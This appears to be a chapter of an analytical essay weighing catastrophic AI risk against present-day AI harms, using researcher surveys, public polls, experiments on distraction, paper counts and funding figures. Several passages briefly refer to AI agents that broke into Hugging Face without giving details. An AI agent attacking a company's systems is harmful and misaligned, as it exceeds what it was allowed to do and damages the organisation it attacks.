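Brauner and Chan (2023) argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that fear of catastrophe is no reason to stop discussing present harms, and few people on either side would disagree. Discussing both is easy, but researchers have limited time, and the two kinds of work require different skills. Auditing benefit systems requires knowledge of welfare law and the history of the data, while trying to control highly capable agents requires advanced computer science. A few projects use both sets of skills, but a funder who can pay only one researcher will usually have to choose between them.

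Prunkl and Whittlestone, who did much to break down the distinction between near and long term, accept that a tension remains. The most extreme effects tend to be the least certain, so researchers who want a well-understood problem will often have to choose a smaller one. Some disagreements are about facts, such as how fast AI will progress and whether early work can help, while others are moral. A person who believes society should help its worst-off members first will choose research on fairness even if they accept every forecast about superintelligence.

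Lawmakers face choices too. A rule that covers only the most powerful AI models would not have applied to Robodebt, the Dutch program or the hospital algorithm, none of which needed much computing power, and a rule against discrimination in public services would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. A legislature can pass both rules, but its members have limited time, and the companies they regulate will oppose each one.

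In some cases progress on one problem makes the other worse. Outside researchers find bias more easily when companies let them examine a model in detail, but publishing a very capable model gives it to people who would use it for attacks. Concentrating advanced AI in a few closely supervised firms might make it easier to control, but it would increase those firms' power over governments, which worries Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen. A monitoring system good enough to catch anyone designing a pathogen with a chatbot would have to scan millions of private conversations, and mass surveillance is one of the harms that lead to collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

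## Surveys and experiments on what researchers and citizens put first

Both sides of this dispute cite surveys of AI researchers. In one, only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. In another, half put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more. The results are compatible because the researchers were answering different questions.

### What worries researchers most

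In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers to an online repository. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers of 4,260 of them. The survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 replies to this question into about 50 categories, assigning each reply to up to three.

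Malicious use came first, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. They want policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

The replies were so scattered that a low score means less than it seems to. Bias, which is central to the case for putting present-day harms first, got only 4.5%, and privacy got 4.0%. The score for existential risk also depends on how the team defined its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Adding all three to existential risk gives 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. That is an upper limit, since some replies fell into more than one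 category and not everyone who mentioned advanced AI feared a catastrophe. But malicious use and misuse are also closely related, and together they come to about 20%. However the replies are grouped, more researchers worried about what people will do with AI than about AI escaping control.

Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5% versus 1%) and less likely to worry most about hype (2% versus 10%). About half the sample thought it was inevitable, and a quarter disagreed.

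### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, asking them to estimate probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 people took part. Each answered one of three versions of a question about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The versions covered future AI advances in general, a failure to control advanced AI, and the next 100 years.

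The median answer was 5% for the general version of the question and 10% for the version about losing control. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the mismatch shows that the estimates are rough.

The newest round is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which came out in September 2026 with answers from December 2024. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The mean was 18%. When AI Impacts combined the three versions, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% at least 25%.

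Opinion moved less than the doubling suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers like 1%, 5% and 10%, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their minds. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers had already given at least 10%, depending on the wording. The researchers also disagree widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania quotes figures, apparently from the same survey, in which the least worried quarter put the risk at 1% or less, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

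Researchers' forecasts are also inconsistent. The median researcher in the 2024 round gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the date for an even chance was 2098. An occupation is presumably a set of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and AI Impacts hasn't fully explained it.

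AI Impacts also asks how much society should prioritise AI safety research. The share of respondents who wanted more of it rose from just under half in 2016 to 70% in 2023. The survey defined safety research as any research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its capabilities, and its examples included both long-term existential risk and methods for finding and reducing bias. The result is sometimes taken as support for work on the long-run future, but someone whose only concern was the faulty hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have been among the 70%. Respondents were also asked to compare safety research with its present level, not with anything society would have to give up to fund more.

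### Why both results can be true

Suppose 100 researchers all think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction and a 95% chance that criminals will use it for fraud on a huge scale. If asked for their greatest worry, nearly all of them might name the fraud. UCL would then correctly report that hardly anyone worries most about extinction, and AI Impacts would correctly report a median extinction estimate of 5%.

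It is still odd that people who think disaster is this likely usually worry more about something else. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people means an average of 400 million deaths, far more than anyone expects from fake videos. Perhaps people worry more about problems they can already see, or problems they think someone can do something about. "Disempowerment" also covers outcomes in which nobody dies, and researchers may not mean the 5% literally.

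A 2023 study by Karger and colleagues provides some evidence for the last explanation. One group of respondents first read examples of rare events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace points out that this result has appeared only once, to her knowledge, and that a person whose real guess was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. Her second point is a good reply to the idea that people are merely rounding, but it doesn't show which of the two answers is closer to what they believe.

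Under Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, a 5% risk of catastrophe would make AI safety work cheaper per life saved than bed nets, even if only people now living count. A 10% risk would halve that cost. If the risk is a million times lower than 5%, the case for the marginal claim no longer holds without counting future generations. The survey median changes too much with the format of the question to support that case, but it does show that many people in the field don't regard a catastrophe as absurd.

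### What each team says about the other's method

| | UCL | AI Impacts, 2023 | AI Impacts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | June–July 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| People invited | 99,516 | about 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Answers analysed | 4,260 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Who they were | authors of AI papers in an online repository | authors at six leading conferences and journals | authors at the same six |
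| Question | greatest worry, in their own words | probability of extinction or similar | probability of extinction or similar |
| Result | 3.4% name existential risk | median 5% or 10% | median 10% |

O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They think that asking for a probability conceals how uncertain and varied researchers' views are, and leaves no room for people who would describe the risks differently. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* add that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat.

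Grace has checked some of these suspicions against her data. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so few people could have joined to register their alarm, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Half of the participants rated everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction. Her best evidence comes from people who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median was also 5%, so worried enthusiasts can't have produced the result.

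But this defence also weakens the survey. If people who can barely remember considering the question give the same answer as everyone else, their answer probably doesn't depend much on expertise. Grace accepts that her surveys' forecasts are unreliable. She thinks they are useful mainly because they refute the earlier claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried.

Grace is harder on the UCL survey, and contrasts its response rate of 4% with 15% for her own AI Impacts survey. This comparison is a little unfair, because the 4% counts only the answers that UCL analysed, while the 15% counts everyone who answered a question. UCL's own figure, 7.6%, counts everyone who started. Among people who finished, AI Impacts still did much better, with a rate of about 14% to UCL's 5%, partly because it paid participants around $50 and UCL paid nothing. Grace also complains that UCL excluded 20% of completed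 surveys, but in the 2024 round AI Impacts itself discarded 23% of its responses because it had invited those people by mistake.

Neither team knows what the 85% to 95% who didn't respond think. Women were less likely than men to answer AI Impacts, and on average they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to answer, but they gave higher estimates of the risk. Both surveys probably reached too few people at the companies that build the most advanced systems. More than three-quarters of UCL's respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and AI Impacts finds researchers through conferences where the leading companies now publish less.

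The two populations also differ. UCL's included social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who only use it, and both groups see AI mostly as a tool that people use. But I don't expect this to explain much of the gap between 3% and 50%, since the wording can explain nearly all of it.

AI Impacts' own data support that reading. In 2023 it asked how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. At least a third of respondents said each one deserved substantial or extreme concern, and more than half said so of misinformation. When AI Impacts asked about concern instead of probability, its results looked much more like UCL's.

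### Surveys after the summer of 2026

Both teams finished their fieldwork long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). One person's estimate adds little to those of 1,580 others, but the publicity may have changed how researchers would answer now.

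In the only survey of researchers since then, the technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 of them in the first nine days of October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, gives the results. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would become a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet most of them thought the greatest dangers came from how people would use AI. The sample is too small for precise percentages, but it fits the familiar pattern that researchers can take catastrophe seriously and still put something else first.

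Specialists in AI risk rank the dangers differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see how the rest of the group answered and then revise their own. Of its 272 experts, 99% had worked on AI risk for at least two years. They considered mass casualties or losses above $100 billion by 2030, and NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* lists the probabilities they gave to various causes:

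- AI that acquires dangerous capabilities, 21.5%
- cyberattacks and weapons, 21%
- concentration of power, 18%
- an AI arms race, 16.6%
- false information, 12.8%

False information ranks near the top of UCL's list but last here. People who choose to work on AI risk are likely to be more worried than other researchers, though they also know more about it. A single very expensive cyberattack would meet the definition of catastrophe even if it killed nobody, so these figures can't be compared with AI Impacts' estimates of extinction.

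### What the public thinks

In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults about AI for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it would probably become too advanced for people to control. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that in another poll, in September 2026, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. People can see a moderate risk of something without thinking it likely, so the two polls don't show that fear has grown.

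Most Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it, according to a poll from the same month in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* Jobs are a more common worry. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, and 73% of Americans thought technology companies had done too little to prevent harm. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* reported these figures in November, after the midterm elections.

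Americans are not unusual in this. In a poll that month, described in Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ*, 59% of 1,800 Russians said the fear that AI might escape human control was justified. The share rose with age, from 49% of those under 30 to 68% of those over 60.

SmarterArticles notes that 85% of people in the YouGov poll who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and raises the question of how expecting human extinction affects people. It may not affect them much. Telling a pollster that humanity is probably doomed has no consequences for the respondent, and a person who sincerely expected AI to destroy humanity would probably want to do more than slow it down.

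Polls that offer a list of harms show more ordinary concerns. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their survey of researchers with a 2023 survey of the British public. Both groups' top three concerns were disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next concern was worse customer service. The groups differed much more on how the risks compare with the benefits. Among researchers, 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public.

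### Whether headlines about catastrophe distract people

Critics such as Hanna and Bender are confident that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present-day harms, but for years nobody had tested this distraction hypothesis. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one part of it with three online experiments in the first half of 2024. The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans in the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

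Hoes and Gilardi divided them into four groups. The first read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read five about harms such as bias, the third read five about benefits, and the control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated catastrophes and present-day harms on whether AI could cause them, how likely they were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be.

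The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophes (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI can cause catastrophes (1–10) | | | +0.31 |
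| AI can cause present-day harms (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI can cause present-day harms (1–10) | | | +0.14 |
| Present-day harms are likely (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present-day harms would have a large impact (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none were true, about three or four would still pass the usual 5% test by chance.

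As one would expect, the headlines increased fears of catastrophe, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of present-day harms also rose in the first experiment, though they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. Reading that AI might end humanity apparently made people slightly more willing to believe that it could do other damage too.

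Only one result favours the distraction hypothesis: the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly fails the corrected test, at 5.1%. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment, with more people, partly to check such findings, and the drop didn't reappear. Calculating from their reported figures, the third experiment is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect could therefore exist, but one as large as the second experiment suggested is unlikely, at least among Americans.

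In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present-day harms than catastrophes, and that the present-day harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both as roughly equal, which is surprising if the catastrophes include human extinction. The same people might well have told YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity, since a poll about a single danger doesn't show how people compare it with others.

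The experiments tested only brief exposure: participants read five short texts and answered straight away, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of prominent warnings about extinction. If those warnings had already distracted the public, five more texts might have made no difference. Ratings also don't force people to prioritize, since a person can give every danger nine out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi did include rankings in the first two experiments, and present-day harms stayed at the top, but participants didn't have to give anything up for their choices.

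Most importantly, the participants were members of the public. A research council has a fixed budget and a legislature has limited time, so distraction could be serious in both even if no voter's opinion changed. Britain's AI summit in November 2023 concentrated on the most advanced models, and an experiment with headlines can't show whether a summit on welfare algorithms would otherwise have taken place.

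### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Critics have mostly made the charge of distraction in newspapers and interviews, where nobody has to list their premises. Torben Swoboda and colleagues (2025) examine it as a philosophical argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, along with two others that are common in the media. To get from talk of catastrophe to the conclusion that people should do less of it, the argument needs something like these steps:

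1. Attention, money and political effort are limited, so that more for one problem means less for others.
2. Talk of AI catastrophe takes its share from present-day harms.
3. With that share back, people would reduce those harms.
4. The good this would do is greater than the good that attention to catastrophe does.

The first premise is true of a grant budget in a given year, but much less true of public attention to AI, which has grown enormously. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles on AI one year, 60 of them about present-day harms and 10 about extinction. The next year it runs 200, with 80 about present-day harms and 60 about extinction. The share about present-day harms has fallen from 60% to 40%, but readers get 20 more articles about them. A critic who says extinction is crowding out present-day harms and a defender who denies it could both be right, because one is measuring the share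 of articles and the other the number.

Whether the second premise holds depends on what would have happened without the warnings. If nobody had mentioned extinction, the newspaper might have run 120 articles about present-day harms, or it might have used the space for sports coverage. Hoes and Gilardi tested this premise on individual readers and found no consistent support for it, but it could still hold for editors, officials or donors. A better test would follow the same committees or funders before and after a burst of warnings, such as the 2023 statement on extinction, and compare them with others that paid less attention to it. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT's release a few months earlier, which drew attention to every kind of AI risk.

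People tend to overlook the third premise. Some problems persist even when they get plenty of attention. Robodebt continued through years of public criticism, although journalists and campaigners eventually helped to end it.

The main disagreement is over the fourth premise. A fire alarm distracts everyone in a meeting, which is bad only if there is no fire. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone will accept a lot of distraction, while someone who thinks the chance is negligible will object to any. So the distraction argument can't show that catastrophe deserves little attention, because it has to assume that first. Someone could also use the same argument to complain that talk of biased software distracts from the risk of extinction.

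None of the premises is about anyone's motives. A company that talks about extinction to distract regulators might fail, and a sincere scientist might distract them by accident.

I think the argument that research on the long-run future displaces work on present problems is strongest when applied to a specific case. If a funder cancelled a programme on discrimination to pay for one on superintelligence, critics could show that work was displaced, and then argue about whether the exchange was worthwhile. As a general claim about society, the argument is still mostly untested.

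### When people think extinction is uniquely bad

Surveys can also show whether people share the moral assumptions behind longtermism. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber put a version of Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars to about 2,500 people, drawn from the British and American public and from British students.

Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly all agreed that human extinction would be bad and that people should prevent it. They also judged whether the difference in badness was larger between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. With today's population, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is a further 1.6 billion, so anyone who counts only the deaths of people now alive should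 judge the first larger. Those who agree with Parfit should choose the second, because only extinction ends the human future.

Among the British participants only 23% chose the second. Schubert and colleagues then varied the story for other groups:

- When the victims were zebras instead of people, about 45% thought extinction uniquely bad.
- When the catastrophe sterilised people without otherwise hurting them, 47% did.
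- When the question told people to consider the long-term consequences, 50% did.
- When it added that humanity would otherwise go on to a very long and much better future, 77% did.

Schubert and colleagues infer that most people disagree with Parfit because they are thinking about the immediate deaths rather than the lost future. The sterilisation version supports this well, because it removes most of the suffering but the future is still lost.

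A longtermist could find this encouraging, since people come closer to Parfit's view when they think about the long-term future, as he did. But half of the participants still disagreed with him after a direct instruction to consider the long term, so they hadn't simply forgotten the future. The last version persuaded many more, but it stipulated that the future would be wonderful, which nobody knows. The result fits better with MacAskill's recent emphasis on how good the future will be than with a policy of preventing extinction whatever the sacrifice.

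It also helps to explain the polls. People can want governments to prevent an AI catastrophe without accepting step 1 of the argument. Most of those who told YouGov that AI might destroy humanity were presumably thinking of themselves and their families. They would have reason to support the kind of spending Shulman and Thornley propose, which is justified by its benefits to the present generation alone, but no particular reason to support research on how values might drift over the next thousand years.

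### What opinion can settle

Researchers' opinions are good evidence about some of the facts in this dispute. The surveys show no near-consensus among people who build AI systems that losing control of one is impossible, which would have been a strong reason to put other problems first. But building a system is a different skill from predicting its effects on society, and experts' recent forecasts of AI's test scores were badly wrong even a few months ahead.

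A government also has reasons to follow public opinion whether or not the public is right. It spends other people's money, and a policy most voters reject may not outlast the next election, which is a serious problem if the policy is meant to last for centuries. On that basis, the polls support rules on jobs, misinformation and cybercrime, and some restraint on the most advanced systems. They are easily compatible with the minimum claim but give no support to the replacement claim.

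These surveys and experiments don't address the marginal claim, because nobody has asked about it. AI Impacts comes closest with its question on safety research, but respondents can easily answer "more than now" when they don't have to cut anything else. A better survey would ask people to divide £100 million among preventing an AI catastrophe, correcting unfair systems already in use, malaria and historical research, and would tell them how much each already receives.

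Surveys and experiments can only reveal what people prefer. Whether a life in 2500 matters as much as one today is a moral question, and a majority can be wrong about it. A poll of British voters in 1780 would have been a poor guide to whether slavery should continue, and it would have left out the people who were enslaved. Surveys about the long-run future also leave out most of the people it concerns, because they aren't alive to answer. Some of the people AI systems harm today are missing too. UCL's survey was only in English, and just 17% of its respondents said they worked in a low- or middle-income country.

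## How research, money and careers are divided and how they should be

Step 4 of the argument is that the next unit of effort, such as a pound or a researcher's year, does more good on the long-run future of intelligence than it would elsewhere. The opinion surveys didn't test this. Testing it requires a fairly simple rule for how the value of extra effort falls as a field grows. It also requires figures for how much effort each field already gets, and these are patchy.

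### Why the biggest problem need not get the next pound

Suppose problem A has an importance of 100 and £100 million of funding, while problem B has an importance of 10 and £5 million. Suppose also that doubling a problem's funding halves what the next pound achieves. Another £1 million then gains roughly the problem's importance divided by its funding in millions, which is 100 ÷ 100 = 1 unit for A and 10 ÷ 5 = 2 units for B. The next pound should go to B, even though A is ten times as important.

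B's advantage lasts only until it has received another £5 million. At that point, another £1 million gains 1 unit in either A or B, and from then on a funder should split new money ten to one in favour of A. Which should be funded first also depends on the estimate of importance. If A's importance is really 1,000, another £1 million gains 10 units there, and A should get all the new money until its funding reaches £500 million.

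Estimates of the long-run future's importance can differ by a factor of ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for the number of future people run from 10^14 to 10^24. Neglectedness can change the order of two problems of similar importance, but it won't settle a disagreement that large.

The rule has some support. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who proposed that knowledge grows with the logarithm of the resources put into science, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who argued that the same pattern holds, on average, for a problem of unknown difficulty. If solving a problem might take anything from £1 million to £1 billion, and each doubling in that range is equally likely to be the one that succeeds, then going from £10 million to £20 million gives the same chance of success as going from £100 million to £200 million, for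 a tenth of the cost.

Greaves and Tarsney call the case for this rule far from conclusive, and Cotton-Barratt expected it to hold only in a middle range. A field with three researchers may gain more from adding a fourth than it did from adding the third, because new people can check one another's work. The rule is still a better starting point than assuming that each pound does as much good as the one before.

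### Where the papers go

The number of conference papers on AI's dangers has grown since Hawking's 2014 article, though the size of the increase depends on how safety is defined.

In a December 2025 study, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences since 2020. They used keywords, and then a language model, to find the 6,442 about safety or ethics. The two subjects were almost equally common, with 2,874 papers matching only safety keywords, 2,959 matching only ethics keywords and 609 matching both.

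Roytburg and Miller then mapped who writes with whom. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations joined people in the same category. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random.

The division is real, but the 83.1% figure overstates it. Of these authors, 51% are in a mixed category because their work matched both lists of keywords. Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact depends on a few people, since the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the fields. But the figure was still 86.4% with randomly shuffled labels, so this dependence is mostly a feature of the whole network, in which a few prolific authors connect everyone else. The map also shows only who writes together,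 so it misses people who read and use the other field's work.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, March 2026, since revised) examines whether AI ethics and AI safety researchers work on the same problems. It compares 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper on how far it discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. By these scores, 95.4% of the papers were "disengaged". Another 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 properly combined them, and 32, including 26 ethics papers, attacked the other field.

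Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, but their scores don't show whether anyone refused. A paper on errors in face recognition has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence, so much of the 95.4% is probably ordinary specialisation. The scores are also rough. People who checked a sample agreed with the model only moderately at first. They agreed more after reading the model's reasons, which may have swayed them.

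The study is more useful to a funder as a list of shared problems. Researchers in both fields worry about tests that don't measure what they claim to, about malicious use, and about how to find out what people value. Their remedies can interfere with each other. For instance, methods for reducing toxic language have made language models treat marginalised groups worse. None of the 59 papers that combined the fields dealt with making systems robust against attack, and only six of the papers that engaged with both fields looked at the safety of many AI systems acting together, a problem that OpenAI's agents demonstrated at Hugging Face.

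The third count, from November 2026, is Silva's *Whose Safety?*, which used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics grew from 318 papers to 1,213, so safety overtook it. Of the 2,182 safety papers over the six years, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Of the 254 papers in either field that concentrated on race, 55% appeared at three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers.

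Part of this result follows from the definitions, as Silva acknowledges, because the models were instructed to count social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem. But a separate check of the wording supported the result. Only three of the 254 papers described the racial harm in terms of safety, even though several had found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harm speakers of African American English. The method would also miss any paper that discusses race only in its main text.

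Silva's figures also bear on the distraction hypothesis. The number of ethics papers concentrating on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, and their share of all papers rose slightly. Safety research therefore doesn't seem to have reduced research on race, although nobody knows how much there would have been if safety had stayed small. The figures support a different complaint, that safety research grew rapidly without including race.

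The same count suggests that the long-run future is more neglected than the growth of AI safety implies. Work on understanding how models function internally, attacking them to find faults and training them to behave made up 72% of Silva's safety papers. Only 28 papers dealt with controlling AI systems, deceptive AI, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. Six were about strategy and forecasting, and one was about the welfare of AI systems. Some of the technical papers were surely written with a catastrophe in mind, and philosophers publish in journals that Silva didn't count. Even so, a funder who treats every safety paper as research on the long-run future will greatly overestimate how much research the subject gets.

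### Where the money goes

The largest charitable funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August.

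The nearest equivalent for present-day harms is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network. In October 2025 it promised $500 million over five years for work on how AI affects democracy, education, culture, jobs and security. Governments pay for both kinds of work. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and studies their risks, reports funding of about £66 million a year. Responsible AI UK, a research programme that focuses more on fairness and accountability, received £31 million of public money in 2023.

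| Who pays | For what | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | AI safety, security and building the field | $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 |
| Humanity AI | AI's effects on society | $500 million over five years |
| AI Security Institute | testing advanced AI and studying its risks | about £66 million a year |
| Responsible AI UK | responsible use of AI | £31 million from 2023 |
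| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | data centres and other capital projects | roughly $400 billion in 2025 |

These amounts aren't strictly comparable. A commitment may cover several years of spending, university salaries pay for much of the research on ethics, and AI companies publish no reliable totals for their own work on either subject. The spending in the last row is mostly on computing power, not all of it for AI. Even so, in 2025 those four companies spent more than $1,000 for every dollar that the largest charitable funder committed to AI safety.

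Among charitable funders, though, present-day harms may now be the more neglected problem. Humanity AI's funding averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. If those two were the only funders, and doubling spending on a problem halved the good done by the next dollar, that dollar would do more good on catastrophe only if catastrophe were more than ten times as important. Longtermists would say it is far more important than that, but someone who counts only people now alive would have to work out whether it is.

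Greaves and MacAskill's figures can be used to estimate how growth in funding has changed the cost of saving a life. Coefficient Giving's commitments have grown about sixfold since 2024. Suppose the earlier estimate of $250 per life at a 5% risk was right in 2024, the whole field has grown as fast, and the cost per life has risen in proportion. The cost is then about $1,500 now, still below the $4,000 for bed nets. At a 0.1% risk, it rises from $12,500 to $75,000. On these assumptions, the marginal claim still holds for people who already thought the risk was high, but rapid growth has made it much harder to defend for those who didn't.

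Evidence that AI agents will attack real companies may justify a higher estimate of the danger from AI, and more capable models give safety researchers better things to study. But the alternatives to AI safety work may also be doing more good than before. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, estimated that aid for health fell by 21% in 2025. An extra pound spent on bed nets and vaccines saves more lives when other donors have stopped paying for them.

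AI safety may be shorter of people to allocate money than of money itself. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into the field over the next several years, but that only a tiny number of advisers can find and check projects for them. Recruiters have an obvious reason to stress a shortage of recruits. If the post is roughly right, though, the marginal claim could hold for an extra capable person but not for an extra pound, because there is already more money waiting than the current advisers can place.

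More money hasn't given the field a secure place in universities. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and much of the early work on existential risk came from there. According to the institute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising funds or hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Much of the research now takes place in companies and charities, where people can move faster but depend more on one employer or donor.

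### How much of the world's money should move

People who accept the case for longtermism still disagree about how far it extends. Greaves and Tarsney accept the standard case for the sake of argument, but point out that it establishes only what they call minimal longtermism. This is the view that philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should put significantly more resources into reducing existential risks from technology. Minimal longtermism is a stronger claim than the minimum claim, despite the similar name.

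Expansive longtermism goes further. It holds that there are many ways to improve the far future, that effects on the far future determine the best option in nearly every choice people make, and that both claims would remain true even if more than half of the world's income were spent on improving the far future.

Greaves and Tarsney use the logarithmic rule to show how much depends on one number. They suppose that the world can spend money on only two things, present consumption and reducing existential risk. It currently spends about $1 billion a year on the risk, or 0.001% of world output. An extra dollar there does ten times as much good as giving it to someone who lives on $500 a year. The best division then follows in three steps:

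1. Sharing out 4% of world output equally would give everybody about $500 a year. So 4% is the level of total consumption at which an extra dollar does as much good as it does for a very poor person today.
2. Spending on risk would have to rise tenfold, to 0.01% of output, before an extra dollar there did no more good than that.
3. The best ratio of risk spending to consumption is therefore 0.01 to 4, or 1 to 400. Dividing all of the world's output in that ratio puts just under 0.25% into reducing risk.

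If the first extra dollar does 10,000 times as much good instead of ten times, step 2 gives 10% of output. The ratio becomes 10 to 4, and about 71% of world output should go to reducing risk. That would leave about $3,600 per person per year to live on.

Greaves and Tarsney think that some longtermists believe the figure is ten or less and others that it is at least 10,000, and they regard both views as reasonable. A government planning the next fifty years needs to know which is right, but a funder deciding about the next million dollars doesn't, because either figure favours more spending on risk. Even the lower figure implies spending about $250 billion a year, far more than the field could sensibly use at present. The higher figure still leaves 29% of output for people now alive, so it doesn't support the replacement claim.

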